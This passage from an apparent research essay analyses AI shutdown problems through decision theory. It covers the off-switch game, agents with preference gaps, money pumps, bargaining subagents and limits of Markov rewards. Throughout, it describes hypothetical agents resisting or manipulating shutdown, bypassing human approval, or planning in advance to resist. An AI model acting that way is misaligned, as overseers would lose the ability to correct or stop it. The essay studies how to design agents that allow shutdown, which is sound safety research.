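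Each of these rules has some unattractive result. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory gives up arbitrarily great gains for a tiny chance of something enormous, as a reward maximizer does when its task utility has no upper limit. A timid theory passes up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, as a lexicographic agent does. A rule that compares routes two at a time with slack is non-transitive.

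How much timidity limits what an agent gets done depends on which goal the designer puts first. If the first goal is to wait for approval, the agent can usually comply in many ways and choose the one that is best for its task. But a delivery robot whose first goal is to make injuries as unlikely as possible may never make a delivery.

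## Should an AI assistant inherit the gaps in human preferences?

Nayebi's agent waits for approval because its designer scores it for waiting. A machine might also wait because its goal is to satisfy its user's preferences and it is uncertain what they are. This is the idea behind assistance games, in which a person and a machine share that goal but only the person knows her preferences, so the machine has to learn them from her behavior. If she can't rank some options, a machine that learns her preferences correctly will have the same gaps.

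### Why an uncertain machine asks first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest such game. A robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

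*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Stuart Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, Alice approves whenever the value is positive, which has probability 0.6. The bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she would reject, which have probability 0.4 and would lose 20 on average.

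Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the gain from asking is

min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first term is the gain over switching off, and the second is the gain over acting at once. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. In the example, they are 18 and 8.

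The gain shrinks as the assistant learns. If it narrows the range to between −10 and 30, booking at once is still worth 10 on average, but asking adds only 1.25. Once the range contains no negative values, asking adds nothing.

### Mistakes and private information

The theorem assumes that Alice's answer is always right. Suppose instead that the assistant mishears her with probability e, booking the hotel when she says no and cancelling when she says yes. If it always misheard her, asking would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8, so asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e. This is more than the 10 from booking without asking as long as e is below about 31%. But if the assistant is more confident to begin with, and puts the value between −10 and 90, it will book without asking once the error rate is above about 1.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking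 a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Neth also argues that an assistant that doesn't maximize expected utility may not value learning at all. The statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximizer never expects to do worse with free information, provided it is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use a set of probabilities, sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them.

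In the original game, this can't be a reason not to ask, because asking gives Alice the better of the hotel's value and 0, whatever that value is. The assistant doesn't have to update its beliefs, since it can simply follow her answer. But once the answer can be wrong, Neth's worry applies. Suppose the error rate could be anything from 0 to 50%. An assistant that averages over these rates expects 11.5 from asking, so it asks. One that follows the worst-case rule values asking at 18 − 13 = 5, so it books without asking.

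Even a perfectly rational human and a perfectly reliable channel aren't enough if the machine has information the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The human observes only which version of the operating system she is running, and the assistant observes only which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

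| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should approve only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. The two do better if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can lose at most 1. The average is then 7/4. If the assistant could tell her which code it has, it could always leave the decision to her, and the average would rise to 2.

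Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. When the human lacks some of that information, however, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often. So can letting them exchange a limited amount of information.

### Learning from choices

Benavoli and colleagues replace the robot's ready-made beliefs about U with beliefs learned from the person's choices, an approach they first took in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). The person sends the robot a record of her choices between acts, which are plans whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. For example, an employee of an online shop may refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back, without knowing whether the customer is lying. The robot uses the record to calculate how probable different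 utility functions are. It then finds an act x that might improve on the status quo o, and either carries out x, does nothing, or defers to her.

The person sometimes makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues model them by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the utility of each act, so she chooses x over o with probability

Φ((u(x) − u(o)) / (√2 · σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. She rarely gets a choice wrong when the difference is large, and often does when it is small. They consider this more realistic than *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which an irrational person minimizes her own utility.

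Their first theorem has four cases:

| | The person never errs | The person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows her utilities | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| The robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs |

Suppose that σ is 1 and the robot expects x to be worth 2 more than the status quo. If the robot is certain, deferring is worth only 1.84, because she would wrongly reject x about 8% of the time. If its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, deferring is worth 1.87, so the robot still acts at once. With a standard deviation of 3, deferring is worth 2.36, and the robot defers. So when people make mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient.

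Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 robots that each learned from 30 noisy choices. The robots never deferred when they used only their single best estimate of the utilities, as an ordinary neural network does. They sometimes deferred when they used any of three methods that tracked uncertainty, and which method they used made little difference. If asking carries a penalty, a robot that knows a person's utilities never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes.

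### When the person can't rank the options

So far we have assumed that the person has a single utility function. But developers often train AI systems on forced choices, where a person has to say which of two answers is better even if she can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing the choice makes a rational person look error-prone.

The holidaymaker from earlier scores the mountains 9 for rest and 2 for company, and the sea 4 for rest and 6 for company. Suppose she chooses by weighing the two scores, but the weight on rest varies from day to day around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She takes the mountains whenever that weight is above 4/9, which is about 71% of the time. Her choices vary only when there is a trade-off, so she always takes the sea with breakfast over the sea without, since breakfast makes it better for both rest and company.

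A robot that fits a single utility function to these choices will conclude that the mountains are worth 5.5, the sea is worth 5, and she picks the wrong one 29% of the time. By that estimate, asking her is worth only about 5.36, so the robot books the mountains without asking. It has misread her choices of the sea as mistakes. This seems to be the best argument for letting an assistant inherit the gaps in human preferences.

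Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person report that she can't rank two acts, and giving the robot one payoff for each of her utility functions. The robot rules out an option only if another dominates it, meaning that the other is better according to every utility function. In a variant, the robot keeps only the options that are best according to at least one. If the person can't rank an act against the status quo, she keeps the status quo. Benavoli and colleagues state that if she is rational, deferring is then never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

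The claim fails when the robot is uncertain and the person has a gap in her preferences. Suppose the holidaymaker has booked a city break, which scores 6 for rest and 3 for company, and the robot could swap it for a week at a lake. The robot thinks the lake is equally likely to score 9 and 2, like the mountains, or 4 and 6, like the sea. She knows which, but in either case she can't rank the lake against the city break, so if the robot asks, she keeps the city break. If the robot swaps without asking, the average scores are 6.5 and 4, which are better for both rest and company, so deferring is dominated.

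The proof fails because it takes the higher score for rest and the higher score for company separately, whereas she must choose one holiday. Benavoli and colleagues do say their results hold where one act is strictly better than the other. This restriction excludes the lake, but it also excludes every choice in which her preferences have a gap.

The lake case violates Negative Dominance, as does the coin toss between the mountains and the sea. The designer could forbid the robot to act unless it might be giving her something she prefers, but a robot with gaps in its preferences would then probably have to give up the independence axiom.

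The robot also doesn't have to pick an option just because it is undominated. If the robot knows that the lake scores 9 and 2, neither making the exchange nor asking dominates the other, so the robot may do either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action in such cases. This additional rule is reasonable because it leaves the choice with her, but it doesn't follow from the gap in her preferences.

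### A command that no task can outweigh

Inheriting the gaps in a person's preferences doesn't make the robot obey her shutdown command, so Benavoli and colleagues add a second component to each act, making it a pair [a, x]. Here a is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, and x is what it does about the task. The person commands the robot either to shut down or to keep running. The robot can follow the command, block a shutdown, cause one, or defer to her.

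They require that the robot never block a shutdown she has commanded and never cause one she hasn't. They also require that the value of shutdown not depend on the task, or the value of the task on shutdown. A standard theorem then implies that the utility of a pair is a sum, u₁(a) + u₂(x).

To meet these requirements, the value of shutdown must depend on whether she commands it. If task values differ by up to 10, shutting down must be worth at least 10 more than running when she commands a shutdown, and at least 10 less when she doesn't. The simplest solution is a bonus γ, greater than 10, for doing whatever she commanded.

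Benavoli and colleagues warn that a robot may fail to learn this from data. If the record of her choices omits her commands, the robot will learn a fixed preference for or against shutting down, depending on which she chose more often. They suggest building in the bonus and having the robot learn only the task values.

But a fixed bonus is only large enough for a limited number of tasks. If blocking a shutdown lets the robot finish three tasks, each worth up to 10, the bonus γ must be above 30. With k tasks, it must be above 10k, so if k has no limit, no finite bonus is enough. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, and the robot couldn't distinguish a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

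They therefore make the utilities non-Archimedean, which means that some values are greater than any number of copies of a smaller positive value added together. Lexicographic utilities have this property, so the robot compares acts first by whether they follow the command and only then by task value.

This solves only part of the shutdown problem. It settles what the robot does once it has a command, but the model gives the robot no way to influence which command it gets. Following either command earns the same first score. If running earns 5 on the second score and shutting down earns 0, a robot that could talk the person out of pressing the button would gain 5 without lowering its first score. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

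### Which of the three are required?

Benavoli and colleagues call uncertainty, incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities necessary. Their stated main assumptions are utilitarianism, expected utility maximization and Bayesian reasoning. They also assume that the robot's only goal is to satisfy one person's preferences and that the robot and the person share the same beliefs about the world. For the lexicographic step, they assume that task values can add up without limit. Choices reveal only a ranking, so the sizes of the utilities that the robot averages depend partly on its initial assumptions.

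Even if a person's preferences are complete, the robot still needs to be uncertain about them, because a robot that was sure of her utilities would bypass her whenever she might err. But this applies only to a robot that obeys her because it wants what she wants. The paper's own shutdown robot follows a command even if it knows her utilities exactly.

If a person's preferences have no gaps, a robot doesn't need incomplete preferences to represent them. Even if there are gaps, a robot with a single utility function may defer to her if it is uncertain enough. A robot must represent the gaps to describe her correctly and to avoid treating her choices as mistakes, but some kinds of deference don't require this.

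The case for non-Archimedean utilities depends on the total value of the tasks having no limit, not on whether her preferences are complete. If each task is worth at most 10 and each counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, their total can't exceed 100, so a bonus above 100 for obedience is enough to rule out options in which the robot is certain to disobey. The designer then needs to give obedience strict priority only if the robot must refuse even a tiny chance of disobedience.

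Completeness also affects whether the assistant reduces to an ordinary maximizer. If the person has one utility function, the assistant can treat it as a hidden fact about the world and maximize its expected value, so it is an expected utility maximizer even before it knows the function. Once it knows the function, it chooses the act that she ranks highest. Benavoli and colleagues don't assume that her preferences satisfy independence, though. If she judges acts by their worst case, an assistant that copies her ranking will also violate independence. The shutdown command also keeps its strict priority, so the whole agent becomes an expected utility maximizer only if her task preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and a finite bonus replaces the priority.

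### Gaps from the person and gaps from the designer

A POST agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Its designer builds in these gaps regardless of what the user wants. A user who needs five hours of work from a coding agent prefers a five-hour run to a two-hour run that leaves the job unfinished. An assistant that inherited her preferences would therefore have a reason to keep running.

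The two kinds of gap also differ in how long they should last. A good assistant should close its gap between the mountains and the sea if the holidaymaker decides that rest matters most this year, or if the seaside holiday improves enough. A POST agent's gap has to remain however much either option improves.

An assistant also has to distinguish a gap in a person's preferences from a gap in its own knowledge. If it doesn't know whether she prefers the mountains or the sea, it can ask. But if she can't rank them, it can't learn from her answer which is better for her. An assistant that asks only to learn then has no reason to ask, so its designer has to give it a separate reason to leave the choice to her.

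## Do exploitation and bargaining force preferences to become complete?

A money pump is a series of trades that makes an agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which trades were coming. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean offers him C in place of A for $20, then B in place of C for $20, then A in place of B for another $20. The professor accepts each trade and ends up with contract A again and $60 less. He could avoid this series with foresight, but Gustafsson constructs others that work even on agents with foresight.

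The professor's preferences are circular. An agent with preferential gaps is harder to exploit, and people disagree about whether anyone can exploit such an agent at all.

### A pump for preferences with gaps

The holidaymaker could lose her breakfast by swapping the sea with breakfast for the mountains, and then the mountains for the sea without breakfast. But she doesn't have to make either trade. If she stops at the mountains, the exploiter has only exchanged one holiday for another.

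Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first trade. Making both trades is irrational, so at least one of the trades must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then breakfast by the sea is no longer on offer and she has no preference between the two remaining holidays, so it must be the first. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does later, so the first trade is irrational even if she would have stopped at the mountains.

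This precaution protects her from that series of trades but exposes her to another. Suppose she has booked a week by the sea, and the exploiter makes up to four offers in turn, stopping as soon as she accepts one. Her gap is wide enough that a dollar or two doesn't close it.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The sea, for a payment of $1 |
| 2 | The sea, for a payment of $2 |
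| 3 | The mountains, for free |
| 4 | The mountains, for a payment of $1 |
| (She refuses all four) | The sea, for free |

She reasons backward from the last offer. At offer 4, she might choose either the sea or the mountains for $1. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to the mountains for $1, which is worse than the mountains for free, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the mountains for free. So as a precaution she would accept offer 3. Offer 2 would then be a choice between the sea for $2 and the mountains for free, and she might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to the sea for $2, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the sea for $1. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $1 for the holiday she already had.

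This argument assumes much more than that people shouldn't give money away. The person choosing has to know all the offers and reason backward from them. Options she can no longer get must not affect her choice, a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. An irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. If her gap between the two holidays persists when one is made slightly worse, it must also persist when the other is made slightly worse instead. Finally, it must be enough that such a series of offers is possible, however unlikely. Gustafsson is arguing only that rationality requires complete preferences, not that they are useful.

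### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that the agent defend itself with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the holidaymaker has given up the sea with breakfast, she won't accept the sea without it.

The policy also protects her against the four offers. If she refuses the mountains for free, she can't later take them for $1, and if she refuses to pay $1 for the sea, she can't later pay $2. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the sea or the mountains for free. Compared with paying $1 for the sea, getting the sea for free is better and getting the mountains for free is no worse, so the precaution that made her pay before now leads her to refuse.

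Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if the policy rules out B for being worse than A and the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. Since both remaining options are worse than A, an agent with foresight would have kept A.

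Thornley's policy is a mild form of resolute choice, or sticking to a plan. Gustafsson examines six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. He considers it irrational for an agent to follow its plan when it now prefers not to. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the pump only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. The form closest to Thornley's policy is to follow a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson concedes that this would block his pump against incomplete preferences if rationality required it. But he doesn't see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan, since the option the agent passed up is gone and should no longer affect its choice.

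He may be right about rationality, but predictions about AI need a different premise, that a capable agent wouldn't follow such a policy. A designer only has to show that an agent can follow this policy without acting against its preferences and will avoid losses by doing so, not that every other policy is irrational. The agent does have to remember what it turned down, and its choice between the same two options may depend on that history.

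### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI risk have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them states what these writers claim.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and its relatives by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey start from axioms about preferences and don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into a sure loss, but they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that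 agents with incomplete preferences can end up pursuing dominated strategies, but they aren't theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions like the ones above.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy refuses a swap between incomparable goods only when it would complete a money pump. This answers the possible objection that an exploiter can swap such goods in whichever direction the pump needs, because an agent with no preference between them won't object. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a forum post responding to Thornley, restates the disputed claim more precisely as the claim that any strategy other than maximizing utility could be made strictly better, and sets out to prove that this is false in general.

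In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Adam Bales criticizes this whole line of argument. According to a summary by Harris, he considers three claims that would let us predict how advanced AI will behave: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximizers do. Bales argues that all three are false.

There are good grounds for doubting each of them. An agent may be exploitable only by someone who knows its preferences and can make a particular series of offers, and if it never meets such a person, this does no harm. Lexicographic preferences violate continuity, but Gustafsson admits that he has no true money pump against such violations and shows only that the agent would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. And since some utility function fits any behavior, we learn little from the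 fact that an agent maximizes one until we know which.

### Two friends and a pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, make a stronger argument that doesn't need an exploiter. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In their example, the members are John Wentworth and David Lorell themselves, who have to share a pizza. The table shows each member's utility from each topping.

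| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David get three chances to swap their pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

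Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. The pair would then have complete preferences, ranking sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. This could be a bad deal for David if offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up much more often than offers to swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have a random draw decide, as soon as the contract is signed, whether each person gives up his veto. They choose the draw's probabilities so that the probability of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The contract then only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both people prefer.

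They don't calculate the probabilities, but a simple case shows how the contract works. Suppose John and David start with cheese, and every offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table gives their chances, out of 64, of ending up with each topping.

| Who gives up his veto | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 |
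| Only John | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| Both | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 |
| John, and David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 |

If both give up their vetoes for certain, anchovy becomes less likely, and John gains seven times as much as David. If David instead gives up his veto with probability 2/3, the chance of anchovy returns to 9 in 64. The contract then replaces mushroom with pepperoni in 3 cases out of 64, so each gains 3/64 of a unit of utility on average.

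The pair now acts like a single maximizer of a score that counts David's utility twice and John's once. Mushroom scores 4, pepperoni and anchovy score 7 each, and sausage scores 12. No way of responding to the offers yields a higher expected score than this contract.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to complete them by contract, commitment or self-modification, and that only a utility maximizer's preferences would be stable. If they are right, a designer can't rely on incomplete preferences to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

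They present this as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. The committee ignores future offers when it votes on a swap, yet looks ahead when it signs the contract. They suggest this combination is realistic if a designer, evolution or a training algorithm shapes the preferences in advance. The argument also assumes the members agree about how likely each offer is. Since the utility function they construct for the general case only ranks outcomes, it doesn't follow that the agent's preferences between lotteries must satisfy independence or continuity.

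### Choosing between whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, rejects the conclusion because he thinks the argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent that compares whole plans could make the same beneficial swaps without a contract.

His rule for such an agent is called Dynamic Strong Maximality, and it has two parts:

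- Among the plans still available, discard every plan that is worse than another. Also discard any plan that is exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeat until there is nothing left to discard.
- Of the plans that remain, discard any that was worse than another plan available earlier.

The agent may follow any plan the rule does not exclude. The second part of the rule only narrows the choice among plans that are already acceptable, so the agent never has to act against its preferences. When the holidaymaker starts with breakfast by the sea, the plan that ends with the sea and no breakfast is worse than keeping what she has. After she has swapped to the mountains, she has no preference between keeping them and swapping to the sea without breakfast, but the second part of the rule excludes that swap.

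Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. He assumes that their preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. The result holds under uncertainty if the agent reasons backward from its later choices. It also holds if the agent makes a new plan at each step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. He shows that without the second part of the rule, an agent that reasons backward may still miss out on a sure gain. The rule lets past options affect present choices, so it violates the separability principle behind Gustafsson's pump.

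An agent could avoid losses in this way and still come to act as if its preferences were complete, because each choice rules out others later. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that trammelling doesn't occur when an agent knows which choices it will face, because the agent picks a whole plan and the set of plans it was free to pick never shrinks. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

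Trammelling can occur when the agent faces options it never thought of. Suppose the holidaymaker turns down the sea with breakfast and chooses the mountains, thinking the choice is final. Then someone unexpectedly offers her the sea without breakfast. She must refuse, because she knows she could have had the sea with breakfast. If she had faced only the mountains and the sea without breakfast from the beginning, she could have chosen either.

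Petersen proves a limit on this effect for situations without chance events. The options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. However many new options appear, the agent's choice stays open between at least as many options as there are classes, roughly the best in each class. If an agent satisfies POST and can compare all trajectories of the same length, each length is a class, so the agent remains free to choose between the best short trajectory and the best long one.

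This limit doesn't apply to the pizza example. The committee can compare cheese with either mushroom or anchovy, but it can't compare mushroom with anchovy, so the toppings can't be sorted into such classes. The same problem arises for most agents that prefer one option to another only when every utility function in a set agrees, since a bad enough option is worse than each of two options the agent can't compare.

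### Permissible plans and actual behavior

In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this changes the subject. For shutdown, he cares about what the agent does, and it doesn't help that the agent could permissibly have done something else. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the rule just "frontloads all the trammelling". If the plan had the shutdown button staying unpressed, the agent would stop people from pressing it.

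Petersen replied that an agent's permissible plans show whether it still has preferential gaps. It has a gap between two plans if it may choose either, and still may after one of them improves slightly. Thornley's proposal uses such gaps to derive that the agent won't give up anything to change when it shuts down. Petersen agreed that permissibility alone doesn't make an agent safe to shut down. He hadn't yet worked out how an agent would behave if it satisfied both his rule and Thornley's further conditions.

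Another commenter described the problem as a series of trades. An agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, an improved version of A. It has no preference between B and either of the others. Under Petersen's rule it can't keep A, because a plan that ends with A+ is better. It therefore has to swap A for B, although it doesn't prefer B. The commenter argued that if A and B differ in whether someone has pressed the button, the agent will act to influence the button. Petersen answered that the agent may end up with either A+ or B, so neither has become mandatory.

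Wentworth's description of the behavior is accurate for a large class of cases. If an agent has finitely many utility functions and can randomize over finitely many plans, any plan that can't be improved for one function without a loss for another maximizes some weighted sum of them. The pizza contract, for example, maximizes a sum that counts David twice. The agent's preferences don't determine the weights, so it may use different ones next time, but that does little to help someone whose agent has already adopted a plan to resist.

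The objection therefore holds against an agent that has only preference gaps. The agent with a utility function for every possible bonus for short trajectories had no preference between allowing and resisting shutdown, so under Petersen's rule it could adopt a plan to resist and carry it out. But an agent that satisfies Neutrality can't do this when resisting makes things worse at every trajectory length, because it then prefers to allow shutdown. For such an agent, the gaps matter as a premise from which Neutrality follows.

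An agent that follows Neutrality+ also has little to gain from bargaining among its parts. We can model it as having one part for each trajectory length, with each part's utility depending only on how well things go if the agent runs for that long. A contract that helped some parts and harmed none would raise the sum of their utilities. Since the agent already chooses the plan with the highest sum, no such contract is available.

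### Agents that violate independence

Under Neutrality+, an agent's preferences in deployment are complete, so money pumps that exploit preferential gaps don't apply. But these preferences violate independence, which is a different weakness. Gustafsson has a money pump for agents that prefer one lottery to another but reverse that preference when a third lottery replaces part of both. Unlike his arguments for the full independence axiom, this pump doesn't assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

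The lotteries X, Y and Z from the discussion of Neutrality+ show how it works. The neutral agent scored Y above X (1.1 against 1), but it scored an even mixture of Y and Z below an even mixture of X and Z (0.183 against 0.643). Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets X or Z. An exploiter offers to go away for a fee of 0.1 units of utility at each of the two lengths. If the agent refuses and gets X, the exploiter will offer Y in exchange.

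The agent foresees that it would accept Y, so refusing to pay the fee would leave it with a toss between Y and Z, which scores 0.183. Paying leaves it with a toss between X and Z, which scores 0.643 − 0.2 = 0.443. It therefore pays, even though it could have had the toss between X and Z for free by refusing the fee and then keeping X.

Thornley's policy doesn't help here. When the agent has to choose between X and Y, the only option it has turned down is the toss with the fee, which scores 0.443. Y scores 1.1, so the policy allows the agent to choose Y. Petersen's theorems for uncertain choices don't apply either, since they rely on a representation in which the value of a lottery is an average. To avoid paying the fee, the agent has to plan to keep X and then stick to the plan when it prefers Y. This is the strong form of resolute choice, which Gustafsson considers irrational.

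A designer might build such an agent anyway, but resoluteness would weaken the case for its safety. In the example adapted from Soares and colleagues, an agent had a reason to build a robot before a coin toss, so that the robot would resist shutdown if the toss went badly. A resolute agent doesn't need the robot, because it can plan before the toss to resist shutdown itself if the toss goes badly. Even if resisting costs 10 cents, this plan raises the average for runs of three timesteps from $2.50 to about $3.29, and lowers the average for runs of two only from $2 to $1.90. So the agent adopts the plan and carries it out. An agent that chose afresh after the toss would allow shutdown, because resisting would then leave it 10 cents worse off at either length.

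Designers of neutral agents therefore face a choice. An agent that makes each decision afresh allows shutdown in this case but can be exploited by Gustafsson's money pump. Making the agent stick to its plans prevents this exploitation, but those plans may include resisting shutdown.

### Would the gaps last?

An agent that can avoid losses without completing its preferences may still complete them. If the holidaymaker could make herself prefer the sea, she would go to the sea, which she was already free to choose. Petersen's rule gives her no reason either to change her preferences or to keep them.

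A neutral agent is in a better position, because its present preferences give it reason not to adopt a preference for running longer. If it did, its later self might give up paperclips to run longer, leaving it with fewer paperclips for any given running time. By the same standard, though, it has a reason to bind itself to keep X in Gustafsson's pump, since a toss between X and Z scores higher than one between Y and Z. Binding itself would make the agent more resolute without making it a reward maximizer, but resoluteness is what led to planned resistance.

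Training can make such changes whether or not the agent approves of them. Gustafsson's argument requires only that a money pump be possible, whereas training responds to situations that actually occur. If nobody exploits the gaps in an agent's preferences during training, exploitation creates no pressure to remove them. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is more relevant, because an agent can gain from completing its preferences even without an exploiter. An agent that vetoes too many swaps may earn less reward, and training could then complete its preferences even if the agent was too short-sighted to do so itself.

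For POST agents, ordinary rewards are a more direct threat than either argument, because they favor whichever trajectory length earns more.

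## When a goal violates the axioms, which should give way?

Ordinary rewards also fail for some goals unrelated to shutdown. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows what she wants a learning agent to do and must write a reward function that makes the agent do it. They prove that for some tasks no Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, will work.

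One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid. Alice accepts four policies (always left, always right, always up and always down) and rejects all others. Suppose Bob may start in any cell and knows only which cell he is in. If always going left and always going up both earn the maximum reward, then left and up are both best moves in every cell. A policy that goes left in some cells and up in others therefore also earns the maximum, although Alice rejects it. Letting the four policies earn different amounts doesn't solve the problem. If always going up earns less than the maximum, changing its move in some single cell improves it, and the resulting policy, which Alice rejects, earns more than one she accepts.

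Alice's goal is consistent. She can assign a utility of 1 to every trajectory that keeps to one direction and 0 to every other, so her preferences satisfy all four VNM axioms. Adding Bob's first move to the state solves the problem, as a richer state did for the inspection robot.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists. It lists the policies that differ from an acceptable policy in a single action, then searches for a reward function under which the acceptable policies earn more reward than all of these. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and these became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

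### Goals that need a fuller description of what happened

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that attitudes to risk cause the same difficulty. Suppose a designer values a total reward of G at √G, so each further unit matters less. The robot can take a sure 5 or an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has earned nothing, the sure 5 is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble averages ½√11 ≈ 1.66, so it should take the 5. If it has already earned 100, taking the 5 gives a value of √105 ≈ 10.247 and the gamble averages ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.268, so it should gamble. The right choice depends on the running total, which a Markov reward ignores unless the state includes it.

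Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only by a scale factor and an added constant, so one total can't be the square root of the other. Abel and Ho mention recent work that adds a running record to the state, which also allows goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what the agent could do. For example, a robot might have to remain able to return to where it started, even if it never does. Suppose it goes through a door and stays in the next room. In one building the door locks behind it, and in another it doesn't. The robot obeys the instruction only in the second building, but a reward that depends on states and actions gives it the same total in both. For any single building, the designer could penalize entering rooms that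 have no way back. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory, because the designer would have to work out in advance which rooms those are, and the point of reinforcement learning is to cope with environments the designer doesn't know.

In these cases we can keep both the goal and the VNM axioms. The designer's preferences satisfy the axioms once the description of an outcome includes the running total or the locked door.

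### A goal that no reward can express

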